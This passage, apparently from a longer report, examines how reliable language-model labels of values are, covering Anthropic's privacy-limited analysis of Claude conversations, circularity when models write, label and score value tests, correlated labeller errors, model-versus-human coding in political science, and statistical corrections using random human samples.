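| Labelled by Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Labelled by another developer's model | 28% | 18% | 10 points |

The second labeller uses the label less often, which may only mean that it has a higher threshold. The informative figures are the differences in the last column. Sonnet 4.6 comes out as more encouraging with both labellers, so the direction of the result holds, but a third of the original gap depends on which labeller is used. If the second difference were close to zero, the finding would be in serious doubt. Even if the labellers agreed, models from different developers can share errors, so a sample labelled by people who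 had seen neither model's answers would still be necessary.

### Private conversations and outside researchers

Users may discuss their health, debts or marriages with Claude, so Anthropic has a good reason not to simply hire people to label the conversations. Its analysis tool, once called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, lets staff see only totals and descriptions of groups. The same protection makes errors hard to find. It also limited the 2025 analysis, because the tool reported only two attributes at a time. Huang and colleagues could relate users' values to Claude's, but they had to draw a new sample of 1.5 million conversations to include the type of response as well.

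In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design studies with the tool: a language technology lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab (a psychology lab at Oxford), and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, information that might help people break its usage rules, confidential information and accuracy. The groups were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. The privacy protections seem to have worked, since specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released data and failed.

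None of the three outside groups in the pilot labelled values, but the pilot shows how independent a study of values with the same kind of access would be. The outside researchers chose the questions, but Claude answered them, and the researchers couldn't check the answers because they never saw the conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that the results are sensitive to how a question is worded and that the resulting errors are hard to catch. Its staff deal with this by revising questions over several weeks, which the outside groups couldn't do because each new set of results needed a privacy review.

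The groups tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could read the conversations. But people use WildChat more for casual and creative purposes, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

Anthropic's guidance for the groups is stricter than the company's own presentation of the value studies. It advises them to read Claude's descriptions as interpretations, not objective measurements. If a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one. For example, if asked about users' attitudes to running, it might infer that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes exercise. According to the guidance, the tool's published accuracy figures came from questions about conversation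 topics, and nobody should cite them for questions about a model's behaviour. Questions about values are questions about behaviour, so evidence that the 2025 value labels are accurate has to come from their own check of 80 conversations.

A single labeller can also create false correlations between the things it labels. In Oxford's early results, users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. Claude judged both sides of each conversation, so a pleasant tone on one side could have affected how it judged the other. The link may also be real, since friendly replies may well put people in a better mood, or cheerful people may get friendlier replies. METR had a better way to check Claude's judgments. It asked Claude to estimate how long programming tasks would take without AI, and found that the estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers.

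No objective measurement of values exists to compare the labels with, but Anthropic could still make them easier to check without exposing private conversations. It could run another developer's open model on its own servers to label the conversations, so that no data would leave the company. It could also ask several people to label each conversation that users have submitted as feedback, before they see any model's labels. The 2025 reviewers already had 80 such conversations and would only have needed to write down their own labels before seeing the model's.

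## Value tests whose labels come from other models

Like Anthropic, which uses Claude to label Claude, researchers who test the values of language models often have other models write the scenarios, decide which value each answer expresses, score the answers or select the training data. Using models for any of these steps saves human labour but can make the test circular.

### Where models enter a test

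Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried to make a model's advice fit the values of the person asking. To get value profiles, they had 959 Americans fill in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, then picked 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. Language models did almost everything else. One wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict, with a short reply for each side. A majority of three model judgements decided which of 19 values each reply expressed, and the researchers kept only scenarios whose replies clearly expressed the intended values. As with the Russian texts on which two models had to agree, this filter favours cases that models find easy. The researchers used the labelled replies as training material, and GPT-4o-mini rated the resulting advice on every value from 1 to 6.

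In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used the same labelling method to select training examples that express a value, such as honesty or curiosity, and later to count how often the trained models expressed that value.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 106 models with about 95,000 people. The researchers gave the models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, economics and social life. The survey's questions have no Schwartz labels, so five language models assigned them by majority vote, and the researchers treated unanimous votes as the most certain.

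*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gave models the smallest role. A language model wrote pairs of options to the researchers' specifications. One option might describe a legal assistant that avoids harm and gives frequent updates, and the other an assistant that corrects past errors and gives few updates. The researchers fixed the labels before the model wrote the text, so they could score an answer just by seeing which option the tested model chose.

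| | Who wrote the test items | Who assigned the value labels | How answers were scored | Who labelled the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | a language model | three model judgements | by GPT-4o-mini | the same models |
| Arora and colleagues | people (an existing set of prompts) | a Mistral model | with the same labelling method | the same Mistral model |
| Zhang and colleagues | survey researchers | five models | by a fixed formula | no training for the comparison |
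| Ashkinaze and colleagues | a language model | the researchers, in advance | by matching the choice | no training |

In Zhang and colleagues' formula, each survey question counts +1, −1 or 0 towards each of ten values, and an error in these weights can affect every later result. Suppose a question about confidence in the army counts towards security but actually measures deference to authority. If models and people answer it differently, they will appear to differ in how much they value security. Applying the same weights to both groups doesn't remove this error.

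Zhang and colleagues report that most models are further from the nearest country than any two countries are from each other. Models and people would probably still differ under another mapping, but the names of the values on which they differ might change. There is some reason to check the names. Zhang and colleagues sorted the human respondents into five types, and three of these types, which include 38.6% of respondents, have high or "elevated" power. Wu and Piper (2026) note in *Lessons Without Borders?* that power usually ranks lowest in cross-cultural research, though "elevated" may only mean higher than other respondents. A direct test would give the same people the survey questions and Schwartz's own questionnaire and compare the two profiles.

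### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Suppose two labellers each give the right yes/no label on 80% of texts. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of texts and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they make identical errors, they agree on every text, but each is still right on only 80%, and the second labeller adds no information.

The same arithmetic applies to a panel of five, such as the one that mapped the survey questions. In the middle column below, all five give one shared answer on half the texts, and that answer is right 80% of the time. They answer independently on the other half.

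| | Independent errors | Half shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each labeller | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Two labellers agree | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| All five agree | 33% | 66% | 100% |
| A unanimous label is right | 99.9% | 85% | 80% |
| The majority label is right | 94% | 87% | 80% |

A unanimous vote almost proves that a label is correct in the first column, but it is no better than one model's label in the last. The agreement rate between two labellers doesn't show which column applies. A rate of 84% fits two labellers who are each right 80% of the time and share many errors, but it also fits two independent labellers who are each right 91% of the time. Distinguishing these cases requires labels from outside the panel.

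Real models fall between the extremes. On average, two of the nine models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested gave the same answer on 74% of questions. If each model had favoured the value-based option at its actual rate but chosen independently of the others, pairs would have matched about 58% of the time. Two models from the same developer agreed on 76.8% of questions and two from different developers on 72.2%, so mixing developers reduced agreement only slightly. The models were predicting what a user would choose, not labelling values, and the answer scored as correct was not always the reasonable one.

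Models also share errors on questions with clear right answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. These problems could be better or worse for value labels, because nobody has an answer key to count the errors.

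The prompt can even raise agreement between models. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) had five models look for passages in German texts that use a moral value to support a demand, such as calling on everyone to stop eating meat because it makes animals suffer. They tried seven prompts with each model. Prompts that required an explanation raised agreement between the models but did not consistently make them better at deciding whether a passage was moralizing.

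Some of the added agreement must then have been on wrong answers. If two labellers' accuracy stays fixed while their agreement rises by ten points, the share of texts they both label correctly rises by five points, and so does the share they both label wrongly. Becker and colleagues measured performance by F1, not accuracy, so the split need not have been even. But a researcher who chose the explanation prompts because the models agreed more would have gained confidence in the labels but little in performance.

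The models also shared a tendency to label too many passages as moralizing. On a sample of 150 passages, they labelled 59% as moralizing, while experts with the same instructions labelled 38% and students 23–24%. The experts' figure may be too low, since the corpus's own labels, which had gone through several rounds of review, put the share at 49%. Some of the models' false positives came from words such as "duty" or "responsibility" in neutral reports. A majority vote cannot remove an error that most of the models make, and the vote of all five scored slightly below the best single model.

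### One labeller for training and scoring

Arora and colleagues started from four public collections of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, using the prompt from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude's values, listed the values in every reply. For each of 15 values, the researchers kept the pairs in which only one reply expressed it. They trained eight models to favour that reply, even if it was originally the rejected one. This reversed the original preference in 53% of the empathy pairs. The trained models answered 6,360 prompts on political issues, and the researchers counted the values in these answers with the same labelling method.

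Suppose the labeller wrongly labels every follow-up question as curiosity. The training would teach models to ask more follow-up questions, and the labels would show a rise in curiosity. This rise would show that training had changed the replies, but a person reading them might see no more curiosity than before.

Arora and colleagues had three annotators read each of 100 training examples per value. Annotators could tick the target value, any of three other values, or none. On average, at least one of the three ticked the target in 76.67% of examples. If each had ticked one of the four values at random, the figure would have been 58%. The paper's random baselines, about 6% and 29%, are for models choosing from 16 labels, so comparing the human result with them makes it look stronger than it is.

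The average also hides wide differences:

| Target value | Examples where at least one of three people saw it | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| violence | 99% | 637 |
| deception | 97% | 1,780 |
| honesty | 84% | 31,483 |
| creativity | 73% | 30,779 |
| curiosity | 54% | 15,758 |
| empathy | 38% | 66,509 |

Empathy had by far the most training data and the least support from human annotators. Arora and colleagues suggest that annotators expect empathy from every chatbot and mark it only when a reply shows more than usual. That is plausible, but if so, "empathy" in the results refers to something that readers mostly don't notice.

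A stricter count, which requires all three annotators to see the target, gives a precision of 77.24%. This excludes the 46% of examples on which the annotators disagreed about whether any value was present. Counting those as failures lowers the precision to about 42%. The annotators read only replies that the labeller had marked, so these figures don't cover the replies it missed.

One of the study's main findings is that training a model on one value makes it express others too. Some of this effect could come from labelling errors. Annotators often confused curiosity with engagement because both show up as follow-up questions. If the labelling model also confused them, training on curiosity would appear to increase engagement. The effects on question-answering benchmarks are more reliable because those questions have known answers.

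A related risk is preference leakage, the term Li, Sun and colleagues used in 2025 for the advantage a model can gain when its judge is the model that generated its training data, or a close relative of that model. Arora and colleagues' study is not a pure case, because their labeller selected the training replies but did not write them. However, one of the three model families they trained was from Mistral, as was the labeller. They also had two stronger models check the labels, and the check showed no sign of favouritism within the family. Meta's Llama-3.3-70b found the target value in 81% of the selected replies and Mistral-Small found it in 72%, although Llama also gave slightly more labels per reply.

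Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test is circular in a less obvious way. A classifier model labelled the values relevant to each scenario. In their favoured prompt, the researchers instructed the advising model to emphasise up to two of those values, chosen to fit the user, and to play down relevant values that the user cared little about. Another prompt described the user's priorities on all 19 values. The researchers then scored the advice only on the values that the classifier had labelled relevant. On a scale where 1 means that the ranking of those values in the advice matches the user's exactly, the targeted prompt scored 0.37 and the full profile 0.29.

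They conclude that selecting the relevant values helps. They may well be right, but the full-profile prompt got no credit for reflecting a value that the classifier had missed. The same pattern appeared when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the advice, but that doesn't resolve the doubt about the classifier.

### Checking the model raters against people

Poole and Jahanbakhsh did more than most to check their models' ratings against people's. In one study, 51 participants each read ten pieces of advice and rated how strongly each piece expressed six values, three that the classifier had marked as relevant and three it had marked as irrelevant. Across the 3,060 pairs of ratings, the correlation between the participants' ratings and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.48.

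| Mean human rating, 1 to 6 | Ordinary advice | Advice with the targeted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Values the prompt aimed at | 4.44 | 4.62 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 |

People broadly confirmed the classifier's division of values into relevant and irrelevant. They also noticed the targeted prompt's effect where it was expected, but the effect was small (0.19 points), and a user who read a single answer would probably miss it.

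The correlation of 0.48 may overstate how well GPT-4o-mini agrees with people. Half of the rated values were irrelevant, and people scored these about a point lower, so a rater could reach a fair correlation just by telling relevant values from irrelevant ones. The main results compare only the order of the relevant values, which is harder to judge. A correlation among the relevant values alone would have been more informative.

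Poole and Jahanbakhsh left the best-scoring method from the main test out of this study so that participants would not react to changes in style. That method combined the targeted prompt with small trained add-ons, called adapters, and scored 0.52. The precaution was reasonable, but the adapters had learned from pairs that models labelled, so they most needed people's judgement. An adapter could have picked up wording that model raters, but not people, associate with a value.

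They did include the adapters in a second study, in which 52 people rated how well the advice was reasoned. People and GPT-4o, the model judge for this task, put the three methods in the same order, but the judge's severity varied:

| Mean rating for reasoning, 1 to 5 | People | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 4.10 | 3.97 | 0.13 |
| Targeted prompt | 4.04 | 3.88 | 0.16 |
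| Targeted prompt with adapters | 3.88 | 3.41 | 0.47 |

The adapters and prompt together lowered reasoning quality by 0.56 of a point on the judge's scores and by 0.22 on people's scores. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge marked advice down partly for the values it promoted, such as ambition or status, and not only for its logic. The human scores are not a reliable standard either, since the annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.10. The judge's kappa with them was 0.21, which is higher but still poor.

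Ashkinaze and colleagues needed people for a different purpose, to check that the options in their test express the intended values. The test measures whether a model infers a user's values or only the user's superficial tastes. The model first sees up to 40 choices in which the user's preferred value always appears with the same taste, such as avoiding harm with frequent updates. It then predicts whether the user would choose an option with the preferred value and the other taste, or one with the preferred taste and the other value. The nine models predicted the value-based choice only 30% of the time. This result would mean little if the options did not express the intended values.

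In the human checks, 21 participants learned which combination of value and taste each of two options was supposed to show, and matched options to combinations correctly in 205 of 210 trials (98%). However, they could have done this from the taste alone. Anyone who saw which option promised frequent updates could answer correctly without considering harm.

A separate check with 20 participants is better evidence for the values, although its result was lower. Participants were told only which value a user preferred, so the taste could not have helped them predict the user's choice. They picked the intended option in 182 of 200 trials (91%). Each check used 50 sampled items out of some 32,000 in the benchmark, so the participants could confirm that the writing procedure usually worked, but not that every item was sound.

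Neither group took the test itself. A person who saw a user choose the harmless assistant with frequent updates 40 times might also predict that the user would follow the updates. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based prediction is not always the reasonable one and suggest paying more attention to differences between models than to the raw rate. A human score on the same questions would show how much of the 70% is a failing specific to models.

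### What swapping the labeller reveals

A cheaper check is to repeat the labelling with a second model. Wu and Piper did this in a study of the morals readers draw from stories. They took plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, translated each into 14 languages, and collected 588 morals from people and 392 from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same two models then separately labelled every moral for Schwartz's ten values.

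The two labellers agreed on 85.3% of the yes/no labels. Each moral had ten labels, so they disagreed on about one and a half per moral. The main difference was that Gemini had a much lower threshold for yes. The two ranked the values similarly by frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.867.

| Morals labelled as expressing none of the ten values | Written by people | Written by models | Difference |
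|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled by GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% | 33.3 points |
| Labelled by Gemini | 4.8% | 0.1% | 4.7 points |

With either labeller, people's morals were more likely than models' morals to express no listed value, but the size of the gap depended on the labeller. A paper that used only GPT-4o could have reported that more than a third of human morals fall outside Schwartz's theory, while one that used only Gemini would have reported one in twenty. Wu and Piper sensibly use the labels to compare groups and do not treat them as the truth about any individual moral.

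With both labellers, the models' morals also over-represented values already common in people's morals, such as security and benevolence, and under-represented rarer ones, such as power and hedonism.

The two labellers may still share errors. GPT-4o and Gemini wrote the model morals, and polished, explicit sentences may be easier for both to label than terse human ones. Some of the difference is surely real. "Fate always finds you", from a Dutch-language reader, does not clearly express any Schwartz value, whereas GPT-4o's moral for the same story, which praises selfless love and sacrifice, does. The selection of human morals may also have widened the gap, since Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of them for looking too much like a model's work. Including the discarded morals did not change the results of their wording comparisons, but they do not report repeating the value labelling this way.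 Having people label a few dozen morals would help show which labeller's threshold is closer to a reader's.

### When circularity changes a ranking

As with the comparison of two Reddit forums, a labeller's errors have little effect on a ranking if its error rates are the same for every model. Suppose a value is present in 50% of model A's replies and 40% of model B's. A labeller that finds 70% of the true cases and wrongly marks 5% of the other replies will report 37.5% for A and 31% for B, so A still ranks higher.

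The order can reverse if the labeller reads one model's replies more generously. This might happen because B comes from the labeller's own family, or because B's training data came from the labeller:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that express the value | 50% | 40% |
| Reported, with the same error rates for both | 37.5% | 31% |
| Reported, if the labeller finds 95% of B's true cases and wrongly marks 15% of B's other replies | 37.5% | 47% |

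A second labeller with the same bias toward B's style would confirm the wrong order. Unequal errors do occur in practice. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's figures for reasoning, GPT-4o's scores were three times as far from people's on the adapters' advice as on the other two kinds. GPT-4o still ranked the methods in the same order as people did, but only because it was harsher on the method that people also ranked last. If people had ranked that method first by a tenth of a point, GPT-4o would have put it last.

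Training a model against a labeller makes the labeller's error rate more likely to differ between the models being compared. Arora and colleagues use the same labeller before and after value training, but the training moves the replies towards whatever that labeller responds to. Its false positive rate may therefore be higher after training, and some of the measured gain may be error. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' test, no model scores the answers, so bias in a judge model cannot change the ranking, although a badly written item still can.

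Human labels are therefore most useful where the labelling model is most likely to treat the ranked models differently. A researcher who can collect only 200 human labels would learn more about a ranking from 100 replies by each of two closely ranked models than from 200 replies by one, provided that the people labelling them don't know which model wrote each reply or how the labelling model classified it.

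## Models as coders in fourteen political science studies, and corrections for their errors

When a model and a person label a text differently, researchers usually count the difference as the model's error. Nakamura and colleagues object that attentive people also disagree with each other, often about the same texts. Their study is the best evidence for treating models as equal coders. It also matters for the standard methods of correcting a model's totals, because they take human labels as the truth.

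### One codebook for people and models

Nakamura and colleagues took one concept from each of 14 published political science studies. Coders had to decide, for example, whether a World Bank loan condition concerned fiscal policy, or whether a United Nations speech treated climate change as a security threat. For each concept, 13 models and three people labelled the same 100 texts yes or no, using the same codebook of definitions and rules. The three people were the researchers themselves, doctoral students trained in political science. They did not train together or discuss difficult texts, since the models would not have had that advantage.

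Agreement among the three people ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive language in parliament. The table splits the concepts at an alpha of 0.4:

| | Seven concepts with higher human agreement | Seven concepts with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between each model and people | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match one person when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
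| Models match one person when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |

The alpha ranges leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. The other 12 models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

The last row is stronger evidence for the claim of equality than it may seem. When two coders disagree on a yes/no label, the third coder's label is always the majority label, so the models chose the majority label on about two-thirds of the texts on which the coders disagreed. A coder picked at random from the three would also have been in the majority on two-thirds of those texts.

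Models did better than crowd workers, the usual cheap alternative. The models' average alpha with the three coders was 0.33, and the workers' was 0.20. Each of the 165 workers labelled 20 texts for one concept, and half of the texts were chosen because the models disagreed on them. Specialists also often disagreed on these difficult texts. Five specialists with doctorates labelled the same 20 texts for two of the concepts. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60% of the time, against 50% expected from random labelling, on texts where the models disagreed.

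### What a clearer codebook does

One of the studies used advice given to American presidents during Cold War crises. Coders decided whether each text was mainly about an adversary's politics or its military, and agreement among the three human coders was low, with an alpha of 0.27. One of them then wrote a more detailed codebook with rules for mixed cases, and everyone labelled the texts again. The alpha among the human coders rose to 0.64, and several models agreed with them at alphas of 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

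The three people had already read these texts, and one had written the new rules, so their improvement is probably overstated. The crowd workers provide a cleaner test because Nakamura and colleagues assigned them to the old or new codebook at random. The probability that two randomly drawn answers to the same text differed was 42% with the old codebook and 29% with the new one. The workers' agreement with the three coders was 60% with the old codebook and 66% with the new one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

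Across 64 versions of each prompt, explicit classification rules raised the models' agreement with people by about 3 percentage points, more than other features of the prompt did. An instruction to reason step by step raised it by less than 1 point.

A clearer rule can raise agreement by settling a question arbitrarily. For instance, the coders disagreed about whether routine thanks and praise in parliament count as emotive. A rule that they never count would make the coders agree, whether or not listeners find such speeches moving. Nakamura and colleagues warn that coding every unclear text as "no" may increase agreement while making the labels less valid. This could be a serious problem for moral labels. If a codebook defined sanctity too narrowly to cover a therapist's breach of confidence, it would exclude a minority reading before anyone had labelled a text.

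### Equal agreement can hide different totals

The three coders had no training, so matching them is fairly easy. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more, and that they did not compare models with trained experts. The trained annotators in *EMONA* were much better than GPT-4 at naming moral categories, though GPT-4 is a much older model.

The codebooks are another concern. Most of the original studies had not published theirs, so GPT-5.5 drafted new ones from the articles, and the researchers checked and revised them. GPT-5.5 was also one of the 13 labellers, and a model may find its own wording easier to follow than a person does. To test whether the codebooks had affected the results, Nakamura and colleagues repeated the exercise on three datasets for which other researchers had written detailed instructions:

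| | Original coders with each other (alpha) | Capable models with the original coders (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Economic or social policy in British manifestos | 0.45 | about 0.44 |
| Nostalgia in European manifestos | 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.57 |
| Type of political violence in Pakistan | only one label per event | 0.64 to 0.67 |

This largely resolves the concern about GPT-5.5's drafts. On political violence, the models matched the original labels much better than the three researchers did (0.46). The models may be better at applying a long codebook with 12 categories, but the dataset dates from 2015, so they may also have seen it in training.

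No codebook check can rule out a bias that people and models share. Three doctoral students at one university are also unlikely to reveal an interpretation that none of them would make.

Equal agreement can even hide a bias that people do not share. Suppose two people and a model label 100 posts for loyalty:

| How the two people labelled the posts | Posts | Posts the model marks "yes" |
|---|---|---|
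| Both say yes | 20 | 20 |
| Only person A says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only person B says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both say no | 60 | 10 |

The two people agree on 80% of the posts, and the model agrees with each of them just as often. The model's alpha with each person is 0.59, higher than the 0.53 between the people. But the model finds loyalty in 50 posts, while each person finds it in 30. The people's disagreements with each other cancel out in the total, but the model's disagreements with them are all extra "yes" labels. Becker and colleagues found this kind of error in practice, when models labelled far more German passages as moralizing than experts did. A researcher who wants totals therefore needs to compare the share of "yes" labels as well as the agreement.

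The published figures also suggest that models' labels vary less than people's. For the seven concepts on which people agreed less, two people gave different labels to about 25% of texts, while two randomly chosen models differed on only about 15%, a figure calculated from the models' average disagreement. For the other seven concepts, the figures were nearly equal, at 13% for people and 12% for models. These percentages are not corrected for chance, so some of the gap may come from models giving one answer more often. Still, a panel of models would probably preserve less of the variety in people's readings where a concept is vague.

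### From political concepts to moral ones

Only one of the 14 concepts was moral. Coders decided whether sentences in party manifestos used moral values to justify a political claim, and the alpha among human coders was 0.46, the fifth highest of the 14. In one sentence they disagreed about, a party wrote that nobody needs a safety net unless the health system has become "a highwire act" from which families might fall. The party could have been expressing care for those families or just mocking a rival's policy.

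A single yes/no label for moral rhetoric is easier to apply than a label for each foundation. A model could reliably identify moral sentences and still mislabel loyalty as care. Value labels are also more like emotive language, on which the three coders agreed no better than chance, than like "taxes", on which they had an alpha of 0.75.

Two findings probably carry over to moral labels. Written rules matter more than other adjustments to a prompt, and texts on which different models disagree are more likely to divide people, which makes them good candidates for human review. Disagreement between repeated runs of one model is a less dependable sign that a text will divide people. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once in ten runs on 41% of the texts that split the coders and 11% of the rest, but Google's Gemma models hardly ever changed their labels on either group.

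For moral labels, the weakest inference is that most remaining disagreement comes from the text or the coding rule. Epstein and colleagues found that raters' own values partly predict which values they see in a post. Nakamura and colleagues found that education, political knowledge and news habits did not reliably predict how well crowd workers matched the three coders, but these are poor proxies for a person's values.

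### A formal test for replacing a rater

The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues replaces a general comparison of averages with a yes or no answer. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 texts, and works as follows:

1. Set one rater aside. For each text, find the share of the remaining raters who match that rater, and the share who match the model.
2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
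3. Subtract a margin, ε, from the rater's rate, because human labels cost more. If the model's rate is significantly higher than the result, the model wins against that rater.
4. Repeat this for every rater. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues set the margin, ε, at 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose a rater does at least as well as the model on 85% of texts, and the model does at least as well as the rater on 70%. With enough texts, the model wins against an expert, where the threshold is 65% (85% minus 20 points), but loses against a crowd worker, where the threshold is 75%. The choice of margin can decide the result, and 20 points is generous.

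They tested six models, all now superseded, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting. GPT-4o won against all four annotators on questions about how climate articles frame their subject, although it matched the majority only 80% of the time. A model could pass on a whole dataset and still fail on some labels. When models rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people, all six passed for sensitivity but failed for four of the other nine qualities. Researchers who use models to label values should therefore run the test separately for each value.

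Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the best possible labeller under the test always gives the majority's answer, so a model that ignored every minority reading would get a perfect score. They propose a modified version for subjective tasks. Omar and colleagues similarly recommend testing groups of raters separately when the aim is to represent different perspectives, and they caution that their own test cannot detect errors that a model shares with the raters.

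### Bounds for texts without a single right label

When a codebook leaves some texts open to two defensible labels, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range, which they call ambiguity-aware bounds. The lower bound counts all ambiguous texts as "no", and the upper bound counts them all as "yes".

If 100 of 1,000 forum posts are ambiguous and 120 of the other 900 express loyalty, the overall share expressing loyalty is between 12% (if none of the ambiguous posts do) and 22% (if all of them do). The range is as wide as the share of ambiguous texts. This calculation assumes that the labels on the clear texts are right, though an extended version of the method also corrects errors in those labels.

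Nobody can check a very large corpus for ambiguity by hand, so the researchers use disagreement among models to flag doubtful texts. They then correct the estimated share of ambiguous texts with a random sample that people read. If the models flag 8% of texts in both the corpus and the sample, but people judge 12% of the sample ambiguous, the corrected estimate for the corpus is 12%.

Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to 4,525 passages on climate change from United Nations speeches. The original study had asked which states present climate change as a security issue. Nakamura's team judged 24 of 200 randomly sampled passages ambiguous, including one that called climate change a "grave threat to humankind's survival" without mentioning conflict or the Security Council. A regression on the models' labels gave a fairly precise answer, as did one corrected with human labels, but the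 bounds were wide enough that an estimated difference between groups of states could change direction.

That result partly reflects how the bounds are calculated. The calculation gives each ambiguous passage whichever label moves the answer furthest, so talk of survival might count as a security claim when France makes it but not when the Maldives does, which no consistent reader would do. When many texts are ambiguous for the same reason, running the analysis twice, once with a strict rule and once with a lenient one, would be more informative.

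Bounds are also of little use for rare values. If 5% of comments clearly express sanctity and another 12% are ambiguous, the range runs from 5% to 17%. The width of the range also depends on human judgement. In the climate example, the researcher who wrote the codebook made the final decision about which passages were ambiguous.

### Correcting a total with a random human sample

A researcher who accepts human labels as the standard can remove a model's bias from a total without knowing its error rates. People label a random sample that the model has also labelled. Then

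corrected share = model's share in the whole corpus + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that the method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model.

If 5% of the comments in a very large corpus express sanctity, a model that misses 7.9% of those and wrongly marks 9.5% of the rest will mark 13.6% of the corpus, as before. These are the error rates estimated earlier for Claude on Reddit. People then label 1,000 random comments, and we assume for now that they make no mistakes. On average, the sample will contain about 4 comments that the model missed and 90 that it wrongly marked. The average human-minus-model difference is therefore (4 − 90) / 1,000, or −8.6 percentage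 points, and the corrected share is 13.6 − 8.6 = 5.0%.

The correction removes the bias but adds sampling error:

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error (points) | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 13.6% | close to 0 | only 13.6% |
| The 1,000 human labels alone | 5.0% | 0.69 | 3.6% to 6.4% |
| Model's labels with the full correction | 5.0% | 0.93 | 3.2% to 6.8% |
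| Model's labels with the best weight | 5.0% | 0.59 | 3.9% to 6.1% |

The estimate in the first row is the most dangerous because it is very precise and badly wrong. In the third row, the researcher would have done better to use only the human labels. Only about 50 comments in the human sample express sanctity, but the human and model labels differ on about 94 comments, so the average difference between them varies more from sample to sample than the average human label does.

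Giving the model's labels less weight solves this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out the general formula, in which a weight λ multiplies the model's label wherever it appears:

corrected share = λ × model's share in the corpus + average of (human label − λ × model label) in the sample

Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased. A weight of 0 leaves out the model's labels, and a weight of 1 applies the full correction. The best weight here is about one-third, which lowers the standard error to 0.59 points. The researcher would need about 1,380 human labels to be as precise without the model, so the model's labels for the entire corpus add as much precision as about 380 more human labels.

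The gain is larger for values that appear more often. If 20% of comments expressed sanctity and the error rates stayed the same, the standard error would be 1.26 points with human labels alone, 0.94 with the full correction and 0.83 with the best weight. With the best weight, the model's labels would add as much precision as about 1,300 more human labels.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) extends this kind of correction to regressions and similar analyses. Its method, design-based supervised learning, gives every text a corrected label. If nobody read the text, this is the model's label. If a person also labeled it, the corrected label is the model's label plus the human-minus-model difference divided by the text's chance of being selected for human labeling. If people read one text in ten and a person changes the model's "yes" (1) to "no" (0), the corrected label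 is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9. That makes no sense for a single text, but it compensates for nine similar errors that nobody checked, so these errors don't bias averages and regressions. On 18 classification tasks, the method had low bias, and its confidence intervals contained the correct value about as often as they should.

Both methods require the researcher to know each text's chance of entering the human sample. Reviewing texts on which models disagree helps improve a codebook, but simply averaging people's labels for those texts would bias the correction. Both methods also require people to label without seeing the model's answer. If they saw it and accepted half of the 90 false alarms, the corrected share would be 9.5% instead of 5.0%.

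### Corrected towards whose reading?

The correction moves the total towards whatever the human labels report. Suppose that, instead of people who make no mistakes, coders with the average error rates for sanctity on Reddit label the sample. If they err independently, the corrected share will depend on how the researcher combines their labels:

| Human label used for the correction | Corrected share, when the true share is 5% |
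|---|---|
| One coder's label | 5.7% |
| Majority of three coders | 2.5% |
| "Yes" if any of three coders says yes | 14.3% |

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* acknowledges that the method can be sensitive to errors in the human labels. Nakamura and colleagues object more fundamentally that an ambiguous text has no single true label to correct towards.

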